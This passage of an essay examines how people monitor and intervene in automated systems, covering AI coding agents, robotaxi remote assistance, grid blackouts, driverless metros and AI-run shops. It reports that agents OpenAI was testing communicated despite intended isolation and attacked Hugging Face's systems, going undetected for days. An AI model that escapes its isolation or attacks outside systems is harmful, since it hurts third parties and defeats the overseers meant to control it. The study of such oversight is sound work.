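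More recent research looks at AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks didn't catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Still, of the 71 uncaught faults for which there were results, they resolved only 28. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

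Beginner programmers resolved 17 percent of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who found a fault spent nearly eleven minutes on the task on average, compared with six for those who missed it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the two groups. This makes it hard for an employer to tell whether someone is really monitoring, because the most useful signs in the experiment, taking longer and typing for less of the time, can look like doing less work.

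These participants were verifying finished code, which should be easier than monitoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing the output can't reliably catch their errors and testing beforehand can't cover every possible failure. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely did so. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, perhaps because they gave it small jobs that it finished quickly. Short runs are common elsewhere too, although a program managing a water utility would have to run for years. In a survey of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

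### Nine days in July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

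OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after it began.

The volume of messages explains less of this delay than it seems to. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, so five people working eight-hour shifts could have roughly kept up over those five days if they had known where to look. Noticing a problem is also of little use unless the news reaches someone who understands it and can act. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging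 Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

METR's investigators had more than a thousand full transcripts from the agents, each extremely long, and had to delegate much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Similarly, OpenAI is putting much more computing power into programs that monitor its models' written reasoning.

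### Displays, breaks and drills

Before giving the job of monitoring to machines, a utility could try to make people better at it. It could improve the display, for example by showing what each reading should be next to what it is, but Bainbridge doubted that this would solve the problem. Operators still won't watch the display if a failure is very unlikely, and a computer that can calculate the right values can also compare them with the actual readings.

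In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better display for an agent that browses the web on a user's behalf. In the first of three studies, each with twelve people, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and participants working with the agent got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers eventually built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed (by 0.18 standard deviations), and when they missed an error, they were considerably more confident in the agent than before (by 0.85). The exact values mean little with so few people, but the dilemma the researchers found is more persuasive.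 A list of every step is too long to read, while a summary of a sensible-looking process can convince people that a wrong answer is right.

The evidence for rotation is better, because Mackworth's breaks worked. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But if the person at the desk changed every half hour, each new watcher would have to leave about when she began to understand the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Short breaks, or a mix of watching and other work in the same room, would suit a control room better, though neither would help the worker judge a decision she can't follow.

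Drills are meant to keep people alert by giving them something to find. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She favoured simulators for rare events, but conceded that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The programming experiment gives mixed support for drills. Participants resolved 28 percent of silent faults in the first round of tasks and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results, though some of that gain may have come from practice. The effect of seeing a single failure seems to fade fast. People resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those eleven cases came from only six people, but if the pattern holds, an annual drill will do little for attention in an ordinary week, even if it improves skill.

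In Bainbridge's sense, an irony is a solution that makes a problem worse. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies this idea to training, procedures and design as well as to automation. The confident users of the improved display are a good example.

### Machines that watch machines

Bainbridge accepted that people need artificial help to notice rare events quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". The modern version is a program that monitors other programs and alerts a person only to exceptions. Whether this is safer depends on whether the person also keeps watching.

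Suppose a person notices a fault with probability *h* and a machine notices it with probability *m*. If both watch everything and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*). *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses this to argue for having AI monitor alongside people. A person who catches 80 percent of hazards and a machine that catches 60 percent would together miss 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for the person alone.

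Automation bias undermines the assumption of independence. Suppose the lack of an alarm reassures the worker so much that she catches only 20 percent of the faults the machine misses, about as often as the inexperienced radiologists were right when the suggestion they received was wrong. If the machine misses 40 percent of faults, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent, which is worse than the worker alone. If the machine catches 99 percent, the pair misses only 0.8 percent, but nearly all the benefit comes from the machine. Out of 1,000 faults, the machine would miss ten, and the worker would catch two of those. Whether catching those two would justify a night shift at a utility depends on how serious they were.

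A different arrangement is to call a worker only for exceptions, so that she no longer looks at anything the machine classifies as normal. If the machine flags 99 percent of faults and she responds correctly to 95 percent of those, about 94 percent of all faults are dealt with. She cannot catch the 1 percent that the machine misses. But people handle this kind of prompt well. Participants in the programming experiment readily recognised faulty code when a check had visibly failed.

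The machine also has to flag the cases that need a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own mistakes. At either rate, people would have to review the system's work routinely, and the cost of checking could determine whether anyone bought it.

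This arrangement also moves the worker further from the equipment. When she watched a pressure controller herself, only the controller stood between her and the valve. Now a program monitors the controller for her, and although it doesn't touch the valve, she can correct the controller only if the program alerts her to a problem. She could keep a gauge of her own that bypasses the program, but somebody would have to watch it.

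The worker now mostly watches the monitoring program. A quiet night may mean that the town's water is fine or that the program has crashed, and she can't tell which from her desk. Another program could check the monitoring program, but it would need checking too. The utility can instead test the monitoring program by sending it false readings that imitate faults. Bainbridge's objection to deliberate failures has less force here, because the test doesn't affect the controllers. The worker can also check a random sample of what the program classed as normal and review the thresholds at which it alerts her.

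Most of this regular, skilled work is verification, which a worker can finish in the morning by going through a list. People keep watch continuously mainly where machines are still poor at recognising trouble, or where a law requires someone at the desk, whether or not that person is likely to notice a problem.

People outside a utility can also notice faults. A householder who sees brown water come out of the tap has information that didn't pass through the utility's software, and she notices it without having to concentrate because she is already using the water. She isn't paid to monitor the supply and can't operate a valve, but outsiders can report a problem before internal monitoring detects it. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert. A utility with an automated control room would therefore be unwise to automate its complaints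 line in a way that filters out such reports.

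## Intervening when machines ask for help or fail

Noticing a fault helps only if somebody can act on it. People can intervene in a running machine by answering its question, overriding it or stopping it. Suppose the program managing a water utility can't tell whether a reading of zero means an empty tank or a broken gauge, and messages a worker. She can answer its question by replying that the gauge is broken. If she sees the program draining the wrong reservoir, she can override it by making it use another, or stop it by switching it off.

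Answering a machine's request for help demands the least of an operator, because the machine has already found the problem, but it depends on the machine detecting that there is one. To override the machine, she has to spot its mistake herself and know what it should do instead. She can stop it without knowing that, but only if it can stop safely. A driverless car can do so by pulling over, but a water supply has no equivalent.

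Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, provide unusually good evidence on all three. A US senator, a state regulator and San Francisco's elected supervisors have each pressed the companies to explain what their remote staff do.

### Advice that the car can reject

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that make or run driverless vehicles. Six replied that their remote staff give advice and do not drive. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes this arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. A specialist can offer information or a suggestion, and the truck's software acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

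Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the most about its staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly every 43 vehicles. The fleet was giving over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty.

Waymo's agents respond to requests from cars instead of watching 43 at once, which nobody could do. This avoids most of the trouble with monitoring, because agents don't have to search for faults. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software sends a request to a shared pool, and the system assigns it to a free agent with the right certification. The agent might check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and then the agent waits for a request from another car. About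 half the agents work in the Philippines, while a more senior team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police.

It is harder to tell how much influence the agents have. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent, can reject the advice it receives, and resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. If so, agents spend some of their time on questions that no longer need an answer, and that part of their work has almost no effect.

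A remote agent's advice can change what a driverless car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from an agent. Waymo says its software can refuse unsafe suggestions, but the software must first be able to tell that a suggestion is wrong. A car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene may struggle to check the answer.

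All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, but Motional described how the reasons have changed. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6 percent as its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. We can't tell from these shares whether the total number of requests fell, but Motional also uses its agents' answers as training data to reduce the need for help, and Waymo reports fewer requests per mile over time.

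### Driving from a distance

Tesla gives its remote operators more power. They can nudge a car a short way forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination. Tesla also told Markey in a letter that they can drive the car themselves as a last resort, to avoid leaving it in a bad position until somebody arrives. They can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software limits them to 10 mph. This is close to direct control, although the car's software has to grant access first.

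One good reason for such a low limit is latency, the delay before a signal arrives. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost 9 metres at 65 mph. Tesla did not disclose its latency. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. This delay matters less when an agent is only advising on whether a road is closed. Advice also needs only a brief connection, while remote driving needs one throughout the manoeuvre.

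Waymo has one tool that resembles remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move out of the lane at 2 mph. By February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training, so it had given people very little to do beyond staying ready to use it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. They sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

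Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for help rose far above their usual volume, agents took longer to respond, and some cars waited at intersections for a response. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

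Meanwhile, people who needed the cars out of the way couldn't reach anyone who could move them. The city's emergency dispatch centre made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, the head of the emergency department told a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least three Waymos that got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

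GSMinfo, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, adds that the mayor eventually wrote to one of Waymo's chief executives demanding that the company stop the service, and that it did. Passengers in many of the cars made stopping harder. Waymo told the hearing that it had held off at first so that riders could reach their destinations.

Waymo's filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m. on the day of the blackout. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited the figure of about 1,600 at the hearing, and Fast Company repeated it. Some accounts, including SFCTA's and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported the stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis. But only 829 Waymos drove in the affected area that day, so some must have stopped more than once. The count also includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so dark signals didn't cause every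 stop.

The second figure is about 60, the number of vehicles that people had to move. According to Waymo's filing, more than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on, which leaves at most 63 that did not. A spokesman told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two cases. SFCTA counts at least 63 in all. These small differences matter less than how long the disabled cars blocked the road, which Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing.

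### How a queue gets out of hand

Staffing that is more than enough on a normal day can become inadequate within minutes. Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. These round numbers are illustrative because Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars send requests or exactly how long agents take.

If each vehicle sends one request every two hours, the agents receive 1,500 an hour, or 25 a minute. On average, 25 agents are busy and 45 are free. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about 5, the square root of the average. All 70 would be busy only if demand rose nine standard deviations above its average, which would practically never happen by chance. A manager who saw a year of these records might well conclude that 70 agents were too many.

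Now suppose a blackout raises the rate to two requests per vehicle per hour. The agents receive 100 requests a minute and can answer 70, so the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait more than eight minutes for an answer that takes an agent one minute to give. Even if demand returns to normal at that point, the agents will need another 13 minutes to clear the backlog.

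The calculation for a normal day fails in a blackout because it assumes that faults are independent. Every car that reaches a dark intersection may need the same confirmation, and the next intersection is probably dark too. A blackout can also make it harder for the people who are supposed to help. Waymo had begun calling cars back to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. If the blackout had also taken down the mobile networks, no request would have reached an agent.

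The real backlog probably had other causes besides a shortage of agents. Seven thousand crossings over eleven hours is an average of about 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had produced a request and the evening peak was several times the average, 70 agents should have been able to keep up, because each exchange lasts only seconds. This estimate assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Waymo had as many agents in December as in February and that all of them were certified for this kind of request.

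In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests other explanations. The cars may have rejected the agents' recommendations. Companies may also be bad at sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays compound. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent's advice to one car might have been useless until somebody freed the car in front. A system that treats each request separately would have trouble working out which car to free first.

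Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year, so companies have reason to reduce surges in requests instead. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote staff are, and can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or run fewer cars.

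When one person marks a whole region, that decision replaces a great many answers about single intersections. That person has far more influence than an agent who confirms that one car may cross, but everyone else has much less to do. A mistake also affects more cars, since every car in a wrongly marked district would act on it.

Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but would not give numbers. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that the company's support operation was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The example supports her view, since the manager would have found no warning in the records of an ordinary day.

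### Stoppages that advice can't fix

Robotaxis that share software and a control centre can all fail at once for reasons unrelated to the road or the city's power supply. On 31 March 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, and police blamed a system failure.

The agents may sometimes be available but unable to help. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. Advice can't move a car with an empty battery, so somebody has to fetch it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that cars stopped on flooded streets in November 2026 and that Waymo suspended the service until the weather improved.

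The remote staff also can't help when a car doesn't send a request. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides earlier in the year and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over similar incidents. The DMV said the latest incidents happened despite those corrections.

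*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways in all its markets, although California's order applied only within the state.

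Waymo issued another recall on 20 November. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes it as a software update for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where somebody directs traffic by hand. Police have always been able to override drivers with a raised palm or a patrol car across the lane, without contacting anyone's employer. They can't direct a robotaxi by gesture if its software doesn't recognise the gesture as an instruction. And if the software mistakes a closed road for an open one, nothing triggers a request to an agent.

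GSMinfo reports that police in Austin, Texas, have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it contact support. This only works when the car has stopped.

On the freeways, the DMV's order to stop worked. The regulator needed the authority to take driverless cars off one kind of road, and somewhere else for them to drive in the meantime. It didn't need to know how to repair the software or to watch any car. Such orders are powerful but infrequent, and this one came six days after the incident on Route 101. If a machine can do its damage in seconds, a regulator could act only after the first failure.

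### Wiener's objection about speed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that people might generally correct machines too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before the brakes can help. People overseeing a machine that acts much faster than they can think are in the same position. They may be able to understand what it does in principle, but only when it is too late to change it. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want.

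The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a good test of his argument, because a grid's fastest layers of control leave no time for a human decision. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, investigated it. Its final report, published in 2026, describes a cascade in which rising voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more of them. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57 p.m. Spanish time, and within 27 seconds both countries' grids had collapsed.

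Automatic defences did operate during those 27 seconds. They cut off blocks of customers, as engineers had designed them to do when the frequency falls. But disconnecting customers also tends to raise the voltage, so it was a poor remedy for this failure, and it didn't save the grid. A person in the control room could hardly have read the alarms in that time, let alone worked out that the usual defence might make things worse.

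Operators did have time to act earlier. Power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the network shortly after noon, and again at about 12:19. Control rooms in Spain and France responded by reducing Spain's exports, connecting more lines and changing how the direct-current link between the two countries operated. The swings died down, but these measures also raised the voltage in the Iberian grid. This part of the day doesn't fit Wiener's argument so neatly, because people noticed the swings in time and dealt with them, but contributed to a different problem in doing so.

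After the collapse, operators restarted parts of the grid from hydroelectric plants that need no outside power, and drew electricity from France and Morocco. They had to reconnect generators and customers in small steps to keep supply and demand in balance, because too much demand at once could have brought the restored sections down again. The transmission grid was working again throughout Portugal shortly after midnight and throughout Spain at about 4 a.m., which means recovery in Spain took roughly 2,000 times as long as the collapse.

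The obvious reply to Wiener is that people can set limits before a fast failure and restore service after it. Engineers choose the voltage at which a generator disconnects, and planners decide how much equipment must be ready to hold the voltage down. ENTSO-E found gaps in this preparation, including in how power plants helped control voltage. People had months or years to close those gaps.

This reply leaves people with plenty of work, but much of Wiener's point still stands. Limits protect a system only against failures that somebody has foreseen, and Europe had not had a blackout from cascading high voltage before the Iberian one. Restoration helps only with damage that people can undo. Wiener was worried about actions that are both fast and irrevocable, and the Iberian collapse was fast but mostly reversible. The electricity came back, but that did not undo any harm to people whose medical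 equipment had failed in the meantime. A stalled robotaxi is a much slower failure, but 40 minutes could still have been too long for the patient waiting for that ambulance in San Francisco.

Whether people can intervene in time also depends on how quickly they understand what is happening. OpenAI had days to stop its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but its staff made the connection only after the attack was over. The Iberian operators began to restore power within minutes, long before anyone could fully explain the collapse, because they knew how their network fitted together and had prepared plans for restarting it. Such plans would be less useful if the program managing the grid had been rearranging it by itself.

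## Repair work and the ability to run things by hand

After the San Francisco blackout, people had to move about 60 stranded Waymo cars. Pumps, switches and trains break down too, and software can't do the physical work of fixing them, so repair looks like the safest role for people to keep. Repair crews are also often the only people left who know how to work the equipment by hand. It is unclear whether they would have any say in running a fully delegated network.

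### Metros without drivers

Cities have run metro lines without drivers for more than forty years. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless line in 1983, Vancouver in 1985 and Paris in 1998.

Railway engineers classify automation by grade. According to Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros*, a grade 2 train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver watches the track, supervises passengers getting on and off, and handles emergencies. A grade 3 train has no driver, but an attendant on board looks after passengers and handles emergencies. Grade 4, called unattended train operation, requires no staff on board.

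Community of Metros, a group of metro operators that compare their performance, found that some lines capable of unattended operation (grade 4) still carry an attendant on every train. These attendants have a task and a paid job, but the trains can run without them, whereas a train on London's Docklands Light Railway can't leave until its attendant closes the doors. Passengers may still be glad of the company. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a survey of 519 passengers, who strongly accepted grades 2 and 3 but were much less willing to accept grade 4. Their worries included the absence of staff, safety, reliability and cyberattacks.

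A driverless train line still needs many people. Controllers in a central room watch the whole line, talk to passengers over the intercom and can hold or restart a train. Roving staff help passengers and walk to stalled trains. In Vancouver they can also drive a train from a panel at the front. The operator puts them on board in heavy snow because it can set off the alarms that stop a train when something falls on the track. Technicians maintain the trains, track and signals, mostly at night. Automation gives them more to maintain, since many driverless lines have platform doors with dozens of motors and sensors at each station.

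Driverless lines still need fewer staff overall. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, a 2015 study of 23 lines, estimated that unattended operation could cut staff numbers by 30 to 70 percent. The saving in wages depends on whether the remaining staff earn more. When Paris converted Line 1, one of its busiest metro lines, to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, the operator moved the drivers to other lines and posts.

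Removing a train's driver can create work for other staff, at least for a while. In a Dutch simulation that Europe's Rail ran for main-line railways, traffic and network controllers had more work when trains were automated, because the information from the trains didn't fit their existing systems and procedures. Better software could fix this. According to the Europe's Rail report, the remaining railway jobs would involve more monitoring, which would probably bring boredom, fatigue and fading skills.

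### Who mends the machines

The metros still need people because machines wear out and somebody has to mend them. For now, that is a strong argument that people will always have work in infrastructure. A leaking water main may lie under a tram line, beside a gas pipe that isn't on the map, in clay that collapses into the hole. The crew has to improvise, and the next leak is different. Factory robots, by contrast, work well partly because their surroundings don't change.

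The argument's weakness is that repair doesn't inherently require a person. A robot that could dig up a main could probably also replace another robot's broken arm. Two such robots could maintain each other, and if robots also made the spare parts, no step would require a person. The argument therefore holds only while robots are worse than people at repairs, or more expensive.

Engineers can also do away with repairs without building better robots. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 850 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable ones on land, and nobody repaired the ones that did. A town can't leave a burst water main unrepaired, but a utility could buy pumps built from modules that even a clumsy robot can swap.

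By 2026, robots had got much further with inspection than with repair. Utilities had flown drones along power lines for years, and some sent four-legged robots around substations and industrial plants to read gauges and look for overheating. Inspection is easier because the robot doesn't have to touch anything. Robots that do touch things have often had a person at the controls. Gas companies have used CISBOT, which crawls through cast-iron mains and injects sealant into the joints while the gas is still flowing. An operator steers it from the street. In July 2024, West Japan Railway introduced a crane-mounted robot with two arms for trimming trees and painting metalwork beside its tracks. A worker in the truck's cab moves the arms and sees through the robot's cameras. These machines make dangerous work safer and can reduce crew sizes, but an operator still controls them directly.

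Any estimate of how long that will last is a guess. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which tests AI by putting it in charge of real businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he estimated AI was zero years from running vending machines, about two from running a retailer like Walmart and five from running health care. On this account, the obstacles are regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world, not a lack of intelligence. Petersson has an obvious interest in short estimates and gave little support for them. He also admitted that his company had not yet found a coffee maker that software could operate directly.

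### Working for an AI manager

A person can do all the repairs in a network without deciding what to repair or when. Suppose the program that manages a town's water also writes a worker's job list, which has her replacing a valve on Mill Street by noon. She does the work by hand, but the program set the task and the deadline. Several experiments since 2025 have put people in roughly this position, though in shops and a café, where a mistake does much less harm than it would in a water utility.

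The first was in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, where a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop with Andon Labs' help. In its first phase Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which newer models and better tools nearly eliminated the loss-making weeks. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also had to approve purchases, because Claudius could not pay by itself, and stop it from making bad deals. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

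Claudius also had a manager, another AI called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, so anyone supervising Cash was two steps removed from the shop. Cash was supposed to stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. It thought the shop may have made money despite Cash's management. Forcing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding Cash did.

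Andon Labs then opened its own shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in 2026, run by an agent called Luna that also uses a Claude model. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while the attendants greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The shop was down $62,000 after its first four months, according to a New York Times report relayed in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It had also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and sent staff messages late at night.

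Kaia Rivera, who unlocks the shop each morning, said she had to "boss the boss" more than usual because her manager, Luna, forgot things. Her influence came from Luna's mistakes, so a more reliable manager would leave her to stock shelves and deal with shoplifters.

A shop managed by an AI called Luna had no manual fallback when two doctors tried to buy something there in June. Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired telephone, and Luna was offline. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the employee on duty had the goods but couldn't accept cash, a card or any other payment, because nobody had authorised it. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken.

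People were more involved in the dismissal than that article's title suggests. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs also legally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay. Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but the people at Andon Labs, who oversee Luna, made the most important decision in this case.

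A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026 went much the same way. Its AI agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed the oddest deliveries. One barista told AFP that the pay was good but that Mona messaged him through the night, forgot his holiday requests and asked him to pay for purchases himself (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). When Mona missed the deadline for ordering bread, the staff bought pastries at a supermarket (ynet, *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*). The café had spent about $38,000 by then and taken in $9,000. Andon Labs later moved Mona from its original Google model to a different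 one.

In trials at businesses that a company set up to find out how AI fails, a worker could be indispensable every day and still have to ask a machine for permission to sell a mug. Only a handful of workers took part, and some of the customers came out of curiosity, so we can't tell from these trials how a mature system would treat its staff.

### Ukraine, December 2015

Running a power grid by hand takes much more than the cash box and permission that the employee in San Francisco needed. The best-known case of people doing it at short notice followed a cyberattack.

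On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. At one of them, operators were locked out of the controls and watched as the attackers moved the cursor across the screen and opened circuit breakers. The attackers disconnected about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. They also wiped workstations, overwrote the software in the devices that passed commands to the substations, and flooded telephone lines so that customers couldn't report the outage.

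The distributors sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within about six hours. The control centres took far longer to repair, and staff went on operating breakers by hand for weeks without remote controls. PubKGroup, a publisher that covers US government contracting, exaggerates when it says the attack took down much of the country's grid, but it rightly credits the quick recovery to people.

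The crews succeeded because they still had the time, knowledge, authority and physical access they needed. The breakers had a manual mechanism that no network command could disable. The distributors employed enough field staff to reach the substations and switch them safely, whereas Facebook's engineers had struggled even to get to their own routers. The number of substations, 30, was also manageable. A utility with ten times as many, or one that had dismissed its field crews because remote control made them unnecessary, would have taken much longer to restore power.

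### What the American law requires

The attack helped to inspire the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, sponsored by Senators Angus King and Jim Risch. The Senate passed it in June 2019 as part of the 2020 defence bill, and it became law that December. Utility Dive describes a two-year pilot programme to identify new kinds of security vulnerability and test remedies, including "analog and nondigital control systems". The Department of Energy would then report to Congress. According to PubKGroup, an earlier version provided $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group to assess its recommendations. According to *Senate Report 115-246*, the Secretary of Energy also had to analyse whether each method was feasible.

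While Congress was considering the idea, some security experts applauded a return to manual operation as a legitimate way to protect the grid, but others expected it to be expensive and inefficient (Security Today, 2019).

The main public result was a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022. This approach means designing equipment so that even an attacker who controls the software can't cause the worst physical damage. For example, a mechanical valve that releases pressure at a fixed limit will protect a boiler whatever commands the computer sends. The approach is sensible, but the act called for a study and a strategy, and didn't require any utility to keep staff who can run a system by hand.

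Non-digital equipment also doesn't have to be manual. An old-fashioned relay that no network can reach still works automatically, so replacing a digital relay with one keeps attackers out without creating a job for anyone. Only this sort of fallback could work for the grid's fastest layers, since no crew could react in time.

American rules on restoring the grid after a blackout come closer to protecting a human role. NERC's standard requires grid operators to have a restoration plan, to train their control-room staff in it, and to test at least once every three years the power plants that would restart the grid. Field staff who would do switching work outside their normal tasks must have two hours of restoration training every two years. Two hours is enough to remind a practised technician of a procedure, but it would hardly teach the procedure to someone who never switches anything by hand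 between sessions.

### How much skill people lose

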